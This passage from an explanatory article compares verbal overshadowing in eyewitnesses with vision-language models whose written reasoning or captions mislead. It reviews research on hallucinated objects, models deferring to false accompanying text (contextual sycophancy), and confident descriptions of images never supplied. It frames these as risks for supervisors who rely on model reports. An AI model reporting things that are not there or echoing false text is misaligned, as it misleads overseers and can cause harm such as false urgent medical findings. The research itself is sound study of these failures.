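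The other main explanation is that describing a face changes how people look at faces. People describe a face feature by feature, but recognition depends heavily on how the whole face fits together. On this account, a witness who has spent five minutes describing a robber's features keeps looking at separate features at the line-up. The best evidence is that describing an entirely different face, such as a parent's, also impairs recognition. Interference from the words does not easily explain this, because a witness is unlikely to confuse a description of a parent with a memory of the robber.

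Yet recognition also suffers when people only read someone else's description of the face, which looks more like interference. Warning them about competing memories removes that loss, but the same warning doesn't help people who wrote the description themselves, so both processes may be at work.

Timing could help show whether the harm comes from a passing habit of looking or from the content of the words. A habit should wear off during a 20-minute crossword, which fits the small effect of immediate descriptions. But immediate descriptions are also more distinctive, so interference from generic words would predict the same small effect. An experiment could separate the two explanations by delaying the description by 20 minutes and then the line-up by another 20. If the harm disappeared, that would point to a habit, and if it remained, to the content of the words.

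In *No verbal overshadowing in aphantasia*, Monzel, Handlogten and Reuter (2024) studied people who cannot form mental images. Describing a face impaired recognition in 70 controls but not in 61 people with aphantasia, who if anything did better after describing it. This possible improvement came partly from their weaker performance without a description. Perhaps they had no visual image for the words to interfere with, or perhaps describing the face did not change how they processed it. A difference in willingness to choose could also explain the result, because the experiment did not separate this from memory.

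### Where describing does no harm

The effect depends on what is being put into words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) went through this literature in *Mind Your Step (by Step)* to choose tests for AI models. They note that the effect does not extend to spoken statements, which are easy to put into words, or to logic problems. It does extend to colours. The pattern fits codability, with description safest where the language has a good word for the thing.

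Naming an object can improve perception. Xie and Alanwar cite experiments in which people found an object faster when they said its name aloud while searching. Saying the name slowed them down when the object was a poor match for it.

An inspector at the press loses nothing by writing "guard open", because the phrase records everything needed to recognize that condition. The wobble of a shaft or the look of a worn surface is more like a face, which is hard to capture fully in words. An inspector would repeat the sequence that most impaired recognition in the laboratory by looking at the wear, doing something else for 20 minutes, writing a paragraph about the wear, and then trying to pick the matching photograph from a reference set. Writing the paragraph while looking, or choosing the photograph before writing, would avoid that sequence.

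### Face matching in vision-language models

Liu and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, asked whether written reasoning impairs models in the way that describing a face impairs witnesses. They built 500 face-matching problems from computer-generated portraits. Each problem shows a picture of one person and then five candidates, one of which shows the same person. All the faces in a problem fit the same description of race, gender, age group, eye colour, and hair length, colour and type. A model that relied only on this description would have to guess, and would be right 20 per cent of the time.

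The researchers asked each model for the answer directly, then repeated the problems with the line "Let's think step by step" added to the prompt.

| Model | Direct answer | After written reasoning | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.8% | 94.8% | −3.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.0% | 54.6% | −11.4 |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 51.2% | −12.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.0% | 29.6% | −14.4 |
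| InternVL2 Llama3 76B | 15.8% | 13.8% | −2.0 |
| InternVL2 26B | 9.2% | 6.0% | −3.2 |

All six models did worse after reasoning, though the larger InternVL2 model's drop could be due to chance. Both InternVL2 models scored below the guessing rate because weaker models often replied that all the pictures showed the same person. Their scores are therefore poor measures of face matching, and the evidence comes from the other four models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error rate rose by 3 points, from 2.2 to 5.2 per cent, which more than doubled it.

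In one of its failures, GPT-4o wrote that it would compare hairstyle and visible clothing, then chose a candidate because the ear shape and hairstyle matched. Hair could hardly distinguish the candidates, since all five had hair of the same length, colour and type.

The reasoning may have lowered accuracy only because the models lost track of which picture was which. To test this, the researchers gave GPT-4o 100 problems with just two pictures each and asked whether they showed the same person. Accuracy still fell with reasoning, from 72 to 62 per cent. This suggests that losing track of the pictures was not the only cause, but with 100 problems, a ten-point gap is not far outside what chance could produce.

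Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on 100 supposedly easier problems in which the candidate faces had different descriptions. With reasoning, its accuracy fell from 61 to 32 per cent. They take this as a sign that the effect is general, but it complicates the comparison with people. If reasoning hurts because words can't distinguish the faces, it should hurt less when they can, yet the drop was more than twice as large as on the earlier problems. The limits of vocabulary therefore explain at most part of GPT-4o's decline.

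### What newer models do

All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the face test on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. The closest recent work concerns depth and position. Chenhao Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, tested 15 open models and six frontier ones on two-choice questions such as which of two overlapping shapes is in front. Each model answered both directly and after writing a short passage of reasoning.

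In the main comparison, written reasoning significantly lowered the accuracy of six of eight open models, by between 1.4 and 9.2 points, and raised that of one by 2.5. Much of the loss came from one set of drawings in which the nearer shape was always the larger. Without that set, three models lost accuracy and one gained. Zhang had also set aside 767 questions about natural images in advance, and on these no model's overall change was distinguishable from zero. Accuracy still fell by 7 points on average on questions about which point in a photograph was nearer, and it rose on some questions about height.

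Written reasoning did not hurt the frontier models. On a harder set of overlapping shapes, score changes ranged from a loss of 1.6 points for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to a gain of 1.9 for GPT-6-Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 85.2 to 84.7 per cent and Gemini-4-Argon from 96.7 to 96.9. The comparison is imperfect because "direct" meant the lowest reasoning setting for some of these models, and a model may do some hidden reasoning before even a short answer.

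Other recent tests suggest that whether step-by-step reasoning helps depends on what the question requires. In *VisRes Bench* (2025), a set of visual reasoning puzzles, switching on a "thinking" mode helped every model at every level. Open models scored close to the 25 per cent guessing rate without it. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) reports that step-by-step prompting raised GPT-4o's overall score by only 1.1 points. The gain came mainly from induction and deduction problems. Scores for spotting differences between pictures, judging three-dimensional layout and counting patterns improved little or fell. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) compares 12 open models with and without thinking and likewise finds that it helps on some tasks.

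*From Perception to Integration* (2026) offers a reason: models can make individual visual judgements without written reasoning, but combining them is difficult. Matching a face is close to a single judgement, so written reasoning has little to combine and may introduce a mistake. Working out from six pictures which machine caused a jam requires combining several judgements, so written reasoning is more likely to help.

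### Forgetting the image or believing the text

The comparison with eyewitnesses is loose because a witness writes from memory after the film ends, and describing may alter that memory or change how the witness uses it. Liu's models still had the first face in their input when they chose. The researchers tried adding a distracting task between the first face and the candidates, as psychologists do, but dropped it because some tasks made the output erratic and others had little effect, since the model could go back to the picture.

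A model that has written out its reasoning still has its internal representation of the pictures, so an ideal reasoner could ignore the text and do as well as before. When accuracy falls, the model must be making worse use of that information. Greater caution can't explain the drop in the five-face test either, because the correct face was always among the candidates and the models could not decline to answer.

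One candidate mechanism is *visual forgetting*, in which a model relies less and less on the image as its reasoning gets longer. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) gives examples from Vision-R1 in which further reasoning turned right answers into wrong ones. Showing the image again, or prompting the model to look at it, recovered part of the lost accuracy. The paper proposes training that rewards a model for keeping its reasoning grounded in the image at several checkpoints. However, *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* finds that a larger thinking budget brings slow but consistent gains.

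Zhang rules out forgetting as the cause of the losses when the reasoning is short. Showing the open models the image again after they had reasoned recovered at most 0.8 points. Replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length, in a separate turn, left accuracy within 2.3 points of a direct answer. The losses therefore came from what the text said, not from its length or its distance from the image.

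Zhang tested this by asking seven open models left-or-right questions about 151 photographs and their mirror images. On a scale where 100 means the answer always follows the picture and 0 means the picture has no effect, the models averaged 70 when they answered directly. Zhang then kept each model's written reasoning, without its concluding sentence, and swapped in the mirrored photograph. The average dropped to 3. In 125 cases the reasoning contained a false statement about left and right, and the picture did not lead the model to correct it in any of them.

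The models often represented the order of the shapes correctly even when they described it wrongly. For three of them, Zhang trained a simple classifier to predict the true order from the internal vectors at the word where the model stated which shape was in front. Among cases where the models had written the same claim, the classifier was 88 to 93 per cent accurate. When a model writes a false sentence despite having a correct representation, the error starts in the description, then affects the model's judgement because the model processes its own sentence as input.

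At this level, the models do resemble people. Wilson and colleagues suspect that witnesses rely on their own generic descriptions at the line-up, and the open models rely on theirs. But the models can do better without any repair to a memory. When a swapped image contradicted their earlier text, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and Gemini-4-Argon followed the image. Three other frontier models, which Zhang ran with reasoning switched off, followed their text, as the open models did. In a small trial, one open model learned to check the image again after training on examples where the image determined the right answer.

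### Explaining before deciding

Suppose the factory requires its model to write out reasons before recommending "stop" or "continue". This order can cause errors in an open model of the kind Zhang tested. If an early sentence wrongly puts the worker's hand in front of the guard, the recommendation will probably agree with that sentence even though the model still has the frame. The mine's system avoids this risk by writing no reasoning, but its reviewer then has no reasons to check.

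When a model's recommendation follows its text, a supervisor can also correct the recommendation by correcting the text. When Zhang replaced the first written claim with a true one and let the model continue, five of six open models became 14 to 35 points more accurate than when they answered directly. A reader can spot some errors without seeing the image. In about a quarter of the cases where reasoning turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model had stated the relation correctly and then drawn the wrong conclusion, for example writing that F is in front of K and then denying that K is behind F. A frontier model that looks at the image again is harder to mislead, but looking again also means that its decision may depend on something that isn't in its text.

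The factory could also ask the model for its answer twice, once before reasoning and once after, and have a supervisor open the frame whenever the two answers differ. Zhang's results give a rough estimate of how many errors this would catch. On 1,600 questions about drawn shapes, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 78.9 per cent of the time when it answered directly and 77.3 per cent after reasoning. Reasoning turned 252 right answers wrong and 227 wrong answers right, so the two answers differed on 479 questions, or 30 per cent. A supervisor who looked at those 479 pictures would find 227 of the 338 errors in the direct answers. With the larger Qwen3-VL-32B, looking at 204 pictures would find 54 of 59 errors. The method misses every case in which the model is wrong both times, which for the smaller model is the remaining 111 errors.

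## Descriptions that report what is not there

Once Zhang's open models had written a false sentence about a photograph, they did not use the photograph to correct it. A supervisor who has only the text can't do so either, so it matters how much of a description is true in the first place. Researchers treat this as a question of *precision*:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{statements that the evidence supports}}{\text{all statements in the report}}.$$

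If the frame supports nine of a report's ten statements, the report has a precision of 0.9. Precision doesn't count what the report leaves out, so a report consisting only of "There is a press" scores 1 if the frame shows a press. Tests of caption utility account for omissions by measuring how much a reader can answer from the description alone.

### Counting invented objects

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced a score called CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It has one version for objects and one for sentences:

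$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences with an invented object}}{\text{all sentences}}.$$

Suppose a camera image from the factory canteen gets the caption "A person sits on a chair at a table with a laptop and a cup", but there is no cup. One of the five objects mentioned is invented, so $\mathrm{CHAIR}_i$ is 1/5, or 0.2, and precision is 0.8. The caption's only sentence contains an invented object, so $\mathrm{CHAIR}_s$ is 1.

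A program counts the absent objects named in captions, using a fixed list of 80 everyday objects that annotators had marked in the MSCOCO photograph collection, plus synonyms such as "player" for "person". The captioning systems of 2018 named an absent object in between 7.4 and 17.7 per cent of their captions. But the list contains no presses, guards or helmets, so in "Worker in a yellow helmet feeds a steel sheet into the press", the program would check only the worker and would not count an invented helmet.

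CHAIR scores also depend heavily on how the tester words the request. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked the model LLaVA for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description" of the same images. The second request made the captions about 40 per cent longer and raised the share of captions with an invented object from 32.7 to 62.7 per cent.

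Their alternative, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The usual version uses 500 photographs and asks six questions about each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The tester chooses the absent objects at random, from the most common objects in the collection, or from those that most often appear alongside the objects in the picture. The last method produces the hardest questions because the absent object is one that would be likely to appear in the scene, such as a chair near a table.

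Both measures are now mainly of historical interest. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, rechecked the photographs and found that 9.3 per cent of the questions with the official answer "yes" should have had "no", while another 13.8 per cent were ambiguous. With corrected labels, the top-ranked model fell to tenth out of 17. Many models also scored above 90 per cent on both present and absent objects, which makes them hard to tell apart. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that answers some questions after a single view of the image. POPE counted 234 of these answers as wrong, but under the new labels 137 were right and 41 were removed as ambiguous. That left 56 errors, and 98 per cent of all the single-view answers were correct.

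POPE doesn't test numbers, attributes or positions, which Li and colleagues deliberately left for later work. A model can therefore score well on it and still miscount the workers or describe an open guard as closed.

### Checking one claim at a time

Current measures split a description into the smallest statements that can be true or false, and check each one. In *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026), a language model splits "He is tall, thin, and pale" into three propositions, and a vision-language model then judges whether each is true of the image. The line about the press would become five claims: there is a worker, the worker is wearing a helmet, the helmet is yellow, the worker is feeding a sheet into the press, and the sheet is steel. If the helmet is white and the other four claims are true, precision is 0.8.

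Splitting a caption into claims and checking each one gives very different results from matching its words. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) scored one caption of about 5,200 characters both ways. Its precision was about 0.30 when its words were compared with human captions and 0.85 when its claims were checked. A wordy caption contains many words that no human caption uses, but they add few claims. The model that wrote this caption produced captions seven times as long as another model's, with only about a third more claims.

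The best figures for recent models come from *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026), for which people labelled about 104,000 sentences from captions by a range of models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. About 6.5 per cent of sentences from the best captioners contained something false, compared with 26.6 per cent for ShareGPT, an older captioner. For many of the models, the most common errors were about attributes such as colour and texture. At a rate of 6.5 per cent, a ten-sentence description would have a 49 per cent chance of containing at least one error if errors were independent.

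The remaining errors are also harder to catch. Saito and colleagues asked models to score each sentence against its image, and measured how often a true sentence scored higher than a false one, where 50 per cent is guessing. GPT-5 reached 85 per cent on ShareGPT's captions but only 60 per cent on Gemini 3 Pro's, and no model exceeded about 62 per cent on those. Gemini 3 Pro, the best checker overall, reached 54 per cent on its own captions. Asking a model to check its own captions is therefore close to useless here, and precision scores that rely on a model as judge may overrate the strongest captioners.

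The kind of error varies with the kind of image. In *DetailVerifyBench* (2026), misread text was the main source of false statements about screenshots and charts, while the errors for film images and posters were mostly about where things were. Someone who supervises a software agent by reading its descriptions of a screen should therefore be most suspicious of the exact words and numbers. *CapProbe* (2026), which tested newer models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, found their captions weakest on counts, attributes and camera features, although its scores also drop when captions leave things out.

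### Why models fill in what they expect

Apart from deliberate misreporting, the best-documented reason that models describe objects that are not there is that they have learned which words usually go together. In an example from Rohrbach and colleagues, a captioning system wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a picture without a fork. They trained one model to predict objects from the picture alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. The picture model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a table, while the word model ranked "fork" first. Among several versions of one captioning system, those that named more absent objects made errors more like the word model's.

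Li and colleagues found the same tendency in the first generation of large vision-language models. In four of them, between 42 and 55 per cent of invented objects were among the ten most common objects in the photograph collection. The tendency has persisted. Saito and colleagues paired sentences from captions with random pictures, so that the image could not help, and measured the probability Llama 4 assigned to each sentence. It assigned higher probabilities to the false sentences than to the true ones. If human readers share some of these expectations, a false sentence may look more natural to them than a true one.

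One invented object in a description can lead to others. When Rohrbach and colleagues blocked a captioning system from naming absent objects, the words that followed changed in 47.3 per cent of cases. In one type of case, an invented cat had led to an invented chair.

Visual forgetting is another suspected cause, and it should make false statements more common towards the end of a caption. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models and 198 images, dividing each caption into quarters and comparing every sentence with claims from a detailed human description. Contradictions peaked in the middle, where the models were adding finer details, at about 10 points above the first quarter on average. In the last quarter, three of the six models contradicted the human description less often than in the first.

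The share of text that matched nothing in the human description rose from 10 to 28 per cent at the end. Much of this text was phrases like "calm and pleasant atmosphere", though some may have been correct detail that the human writer had left out. Because the check used a human text instead of the image, the absolute error rates are also less reliable than the pattern. Still, fading attention alone doesn't easily explain the pattern, since a model that is relying less on the image may become vague instead of making things up.

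Training can make a captioning system invent more objects or fewer. In 2018 it was common to train these systems directly on CIDEr, a score for similarity to human captions. For one system this raised CIDEr from 107.6 to 117.2 and the share of captions with an invented object from 8.4 to 13.6 per cent. CIDEr rewards the words a human would probably have used, and a likely word can raise the score even when the object isn't there. For another system, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 10.7 to 8.2 per cent after training to produce captions that a second network could not distinguish from human ones.

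Hu and colleagues found that when their reward simply gave more weight to detail later in the caption, 29.1 per cent of the final quarter was false, compared with 23.5 per cent when they used separate rewards for supported detail in the middle and for avoiding filler at the end.

### When accompanying text changes the description

A model at the factory might receive a maintenance log along with the frame. If the log records the guard as closed but the frame shows it open, the supervisor needs the model to report the conflict. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tests how models handle such conflicts. The paper uses the term *contextual sycophancy* for cases where external text overrides what the image shows, by analogy with a chatbot that agrees with whatever its user believes.

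Half of the 998 cases use ordinary photographs, and half use AI-generated pictures of scenes that defy common sense. Each case includes a question and one sentence of text, which can be true, false or irrelevant. For the AI-generated pictures, the false sentence supports the answer that would normally be right, so a model that follows the text is clearly wrong about the picture.

Their remedy has two steps. First, a *witness* sees the picture and the question, but not the text, and writes an account. Then an *arbiter* receives the question, the text and the witness's account, but not the picture. The researchers instruct it to prefer the witness's account when the witness is confident and contradicts the text, and to rely on the text when the witness is unsure or reports that the detail isn't visible. The same model fills both roles. For comparison, the researchers also ran the two steps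 with a witness that had read the text.

The table gives accuracy on the strange pictures. All columns except the first and third involve a false sentence somewhere in the process.

| Model | Image only | Image and false text together | Blind witness alone | Witness who read the text, then arbiter | Blind witness, then arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 7.9% | 49.7% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
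| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3% | 66.7% | 54.9% | 81.8% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 35.7% | 41.7% | 35.9% | 75.6% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 52.3% | 39.7% | 71.7% | 79.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1% | 49.3% | 32.5% | 64.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 56.2% | 77.8% | 48.3% | 64.5% | 68.0% |

GPT-5.1 accepted the text's false claim in 92 per cent of cases, even though it had been instructed to prioritise the image. The rate was 8.4 per cent when a blind witness had described the picture first.

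The other five models did better with false text than with no text at all. Perhaps even a false sentence helps a model find the part of an odd picture that the question is about. The prompts also differed, since the image-only prompt had no instruction to favour the image.

Most of the remedy's benefit comes from working in two steps. Hiding the text, measured by the difference between the last two columns, raised scores by 20.5 points for GPT-5.1 and by between 3 and 9 for four other models, but lowered Kimi-K2.5's score by 5. The arbiter also added between 20 and 44 points to the blind witness's own score, though some of that gain may only reflect the arbiter turning a long account into a direct answer.

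GPT-5.1's 7.9 per cent is not a rate to expect in practice, because Gemini 3 Flash wrote the false sentences under instructions to make them as misleading as possible for each picture. When GPT-4o wrote new false sentences for 100 of the pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68 per cent with image and text together and 85 per cent with the two-step method. On the same test, three other models all did better with image and text together than with the two-step method. The best arrangement therefore depends on the model and the source of the text, and a factory would have to test its own combination.

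Supervisors have another reason to want a description of the camera footage written without access to the log. If the log records the guard as closed and the model's description agrees, the supervisor will naturally count two pieces of evidence. If the model took the claim from the log, there is only one, and the description hides the conflict the camera was meant to reveal. A factory could keep the description made without the log and show it next to the log, whatever the model concludes afterwards.

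### Answers about images that never arrived

Most false additions occur in descriptions of a real image, but in *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) studied models that describe an image nobody gave them. They sent 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" with no image attached. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing image more than 60 per cent of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions of the kind commonly used in benchmarks, the rate for most models rose to 90 to 100 per cent.

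These *mirages* tend to report disease. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most frequent single outcomes, but diseases together outnumbered them, and they included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If an upload fails, the next program or doctor may receive an urgent finding about an image the model never saw.

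A model can also answer correctly about an image it was never shown. On six standard benchmarks, four frontier models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy on average when researchers removed the images. A small text-only model, trained on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays, beat radiologists on a held-out test by more than 10 per cent. High benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that a model used the image. Convincing explanations are weak evidence too, because the text-only model could also write them.

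Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without images, which left about a quarter. On a set of microscopy questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 15.4 per cent. That drop overstates the problem, because random guessing among the five options would score 20 per cent and the filter keeps the questions on which clues in the text lead to a wrong answer.

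Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to ordinary training. Let $Q$ be a question, $V$ the image and $A$ the answer. Training minimizes a loss $\mathcal{L}$, which is the model's average surprise at the correct answer. Comparing the best model that ignores images with the best one that uses them gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ignores image}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{uses image}} = I(A; V \mid Q),$$

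the information that the image adds once the question is known. If guards are open in 2 per cent of frames, this is at most 0.14 bits for the question "Is the guard open?" A model that never looks, and always gives an open guard a 2 per cent chance, is only that far from perfect, so training puts little pressure on it to look. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, and nothing in them teaches a model to decline.

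Their method first trains the part of the model that links images to language to match questions with the right images. It then shows the model each question four times: with the right image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field, and a wrong image from another field. The model should decline to answer in the last three cases. Across ten models, the mirage rate on these invalid images fell from 45–88 per cent to 3–18 per cent.

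In the controls, further training of one model on valid images alone raised its mirage rate from 45 to 96 per cent. When the training also included practice at refusing unanswerable questions about valid images, the rate was still 77 per cent. Models apparently learn to decline when an image is missing or wrong only if their training includes both kinds of case.

After training, models also decline more good images. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate rose from 2.6 per cent to an average of 14.8 per cent over four training runs, with individual runs ranging from 3.5 to 25 per cent. The mirage rate fell from 74 to 0.4 per cent for black images, but only from 38 to 24 per cent for wrong images from the same field. Comparison with human labels suggests that the automatic judge counted too many responses as mirages, so the true rates are probably lower both before and after training.

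A dead camera at the factory would send black frames, which a model can learn to reject. A frozen camera that keeps sending yesterday's frame is worse, because the frame shows a press and a guard, so the model has no reason to reject it. Ordinary software can catch this by checking the time stamp, and can also confirm that an image arrived before anyone asks a model about it.

Asadi and colleagues also suggest comparing a model's answers with and without the image. At the press, this would work only over many frames, because the answer for any single frame is usually "closed", and a model would give that answer whether or not it used the image.

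### When an addition costs more than an omission

As in the earlier example, the penalty is 1 for a stop and 100 for a missed fault. The fault here is an open guard, which appears in 2 per cent of frames. If the model never mentions the guard, the best policy is still to stop every time, at a penalty of 1 per frame.

Now suppose the model always reports on the guard. In 10,000 frames, it reports every closed guard correctly but reports 150 of the 200 open guards as closed, perhaps because guards are usually closed or because the log listed them as closed. It is right in 98.5 per cent of frames. A supervisor who believes it makes 50 stops and misses 150 open guards. The average loss is (50 + 150 × 100)/10,000 = 1.505 per frame, about 50 per cent more than with no information about the guard.

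A supervisor who knew the error rates would still stop, as with the terser line in the earlier table, because the chance that the guard is open after a report of "guard closed" is still 1.5 per cent. The damage comes when a supervisor believes a fluent statement without allowing for error. If a line doesn't mention the guard, a supervisor who expects it to can ask, but a false "guard closed" gives them no apparent reason to.

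The reverse holds when people assume that nothing is wrong unless a problem is reported. If the supervisor opens the frame only when a line mentions a problem, an invented open guard leads to one unnecessary check, while an omitted one leads to a loss of 100. The cautious line was therefore worth the most despite its false alarms, provided that the supervisor keeps responding to it. An invented fault also gives people something specific to look for, so anyone who opens the frame can refute it.

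Readers differ in how they weigh the two errors, even when the stakes are low. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a study of visually impaired people who used automatic captions, in which some cared more about coverage and others more about correctness.

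## Descriptions that leave out what is there

Anyone can count the statements in a report, so precision has an obvious denominator. Omission has no such denominator. A frame of the press shows the guard, the worker's gloves, the number of bolts on the housing and the scratches on each bolt, and nobody could list every fact in it. To call a description incomplete, a critic needs some set of questions that it ought to answer. For a set of questions $Q$,

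$$\text{recall}_Q = \frac{\text{questions in } Q \text{ that a reader can answer from the description}}{\text{questions in } Q \text{ that a viewer can answer from the evidence}}.$$

The caption "Worker in a yellow helmet feeds a steel sheet into the press" has a recall of 1 for a safety officer counting helmets and 0 for a supervisor who needs to know about the guard on the press. Caption utility is recall over a large set of questions chosen to match how people or programs will use the description.

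### Answering from the caption alone

The largest test of this kind is CaptionQA, which Yang and colleagues released in November 2025. It has 657 images: everyday photographs, screenshots of documents, product pages from online shops, and "embodied" scenes from robots, room scans and cameras people wear. Experts working with GPT-5 listed the information that practical uses of each kind of image require, 69 categories in all. Three OpenAI models then wrote multiple-choice questions for each category. The final set has 33,027 questions, about 50 per image.

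A question tests the caption only if answering it requires information from the image. The researchers therefore gave each question to a text-only model ten times and dropped the question if the model beat guessing by more than a small margin. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered the remaining questions with the image. Questions where both models agreed with the proposed answer went straight into the benchmark, and people reviewed the rest.

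The model under test writes its caption without knowing the questions. A text-only language model, Qwen2.5-72B, then answers every question from the caption. Except on yes-or-no questions, it can also choose "Cannot answer from the caption". With $K$ real options, the score for a question is

$$s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{for the correct answer,} \\ 0 & \text{for a wrong answer,} \\ \frac{1}{K} + 0.05 & \text{for declining to answer.} \end{cases}$$

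With four options, declining to answer earns 0.30, while a random guess earns 0.25 on average. A caption that misleads the reader therefore scores worse than one that leaves the matter out. The scoring rule treats every detail the same, although at the press, failing to mention an open guard can lead to a loss of 100, and failing to mention a glove leads to none. Without a caption, the reader declined 92.6 per cent of the time, so it rarely made up an answer.

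### How much the captions lost

Yang and colleagues measured the loss by comparing each model's accuracy when given the image with the reader's accuracy when given only that model's caption. The losses are differences in percentage points, although the paper reports them as percentages. GPT-5 answered about 98 per cent of the questions correctly from the images, and the reader answered about 89 per cent correctly from GPT-5's captions.

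| Model | Everyday photographs | Documents | Product pages | Embodied scenes | Average loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.3 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 13.8 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.0 | 10.1 | 5.0 | 15.8 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 4.9 | 17.0 | 11.0 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 17.1 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 24.9 | 14.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.4 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 29.1 | 16.4 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 22.4 | 18.5 | 14.5 | 27.5 | 20.7 |
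| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 34.1 | 28.7 | 25.0 | 41.8 | 32.4 |

Every model lost the most points on embodied scenes. Only LLaVA-OneVision-7B, an open model from 2024, lost more than 40 points there, so that figure is best read as a result for an older model.

How well a model answers questions about an image turned out to be a poor guide to how useful its captions are. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B were only 1.1 points apart when they could see the images, but 17.2 points apart on captions. (The paper's introduction gives the caption gap for this pair as 32 points, but that is the gap between GPT-5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which were already 9 points apart on images.) When writing a caption, a model has to decide what is worth mentioning without a question to direct it.

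Two features of the test probably exaggerate the losses. First, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro helped to select the questions, and those they answered correctly from the image were most easily included, which inflates their accuracy with images. Second, Qwen2.5-72B, the model that answers questions from the captions, may overlook something that a caption does contain. On a shared pool of captions, it was slightly less accurate than GPT-5, which the researchers rejected for this role because it was too slow.

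Accuracy counts a declined question as an error, so these losses combine omissions with false additions. The detailed results allow a rough separation of the two. About 30 per cent of the questions on everyday photographs offer no way to decline. After adjusting for that, the reader answered about 87 per cent of all the photograph questions correctly from GPT-5's captions, declined 7 per cent and got 6 per cent wrong. With captions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, it answered 71 per cent correctly, declined 17 per cent and got 12 per cent wrong. Most of the difference between the two models therefore comes from material that Claude's captions left out. On documents, by contrast, the reader declined only 3 per cent of the questions and got 8 per cent wrong when using long captions from GPT-5. This fits the earlier finding that misread text is the main source of false statements about screenshots.

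### Why another test found almost no loss

In *Perception or Reasoning?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much smaller losses. They gave four open models 200 questions from each of 17 benchmarks. Each model answered every question twice, once from the image and once from only an exhaustive description of the image that it had written without seeing the question. Average accuracy across the benchmarks was 0.1 to 3.4 points lower from the descriptions, depending on the model.

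Much of the disagreement probably comes from the questions. Many standard benchmarks have one question per image, about its main content, and the image may be simple. One example in *Perception or Reasoning?* is a purple rectangle with sides marked 2 cm and 3 cm, which a few sentences can describe completely. CaptionQA has about 50 questions per image, covering details as small as the orientation of an object, and excludes questions that a model can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues found that frontier models keep most of their accuracy on several standard benchmarks when they get no image at all. Replacing the image with a description cannot lower the part of a score that doesn't depend on the image.

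The two tests also use different readers. In the self-description test, the model reads its own description and has no option to decline, so it sometimes guesses correctly about a detail it left out. If CaptionQA's reader had guessed whenever it declined, the 19-point loss for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on photographs would have shrunk by about 4 points, so the lack of that option explains only a small part of the gap.

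The other big difference is how much each model could see to begin with. *Perception or Reasoning?* reports that the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, working from the image, correctly answers only about 25 per cent of the questions in PerceptionBench, a test of fine visual detail. Replacing the image with the model's own description therefore can't lower its accuracy much. In terms of the data-processing inequality, information can be lost when the model perceives the image and again when it describes it. The self-description test measures only the second loss, because the model misses the same details in both conditions. An overseer who has only the text is affected by both losses.

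The same study suggests how much the four models had failed to see. The researchers took the questions each model had got wrong and supplied a description by Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Luna, again written without the question. With these descriptions, the models corrected between 43 and 48 per cent of their errors, averaged over the benchmarks. These figures overstate the benefit, because each model had several attempts at each question and would sometimes have been right by luck. Still, a description by a model that sees better can help a weak model more than the image itself does.

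So a small loss on self-description is good evidence that a model can put into words what it needs to answer ordinary benchmark questions, but weak evidence that the text would answer the more detailed questions supervisors often have.

### What vanished from an agent's memory

The problem is hardest for robots and software assistants that store captions in place of images, when those captions are written without knowing what questions they will need to answer. In *Read Before You Use*, Kim, Min and Jung (2026) tested this with stored histories that included screenshots of computer tasks, views from games and simulated homes, and photographs from daily life.

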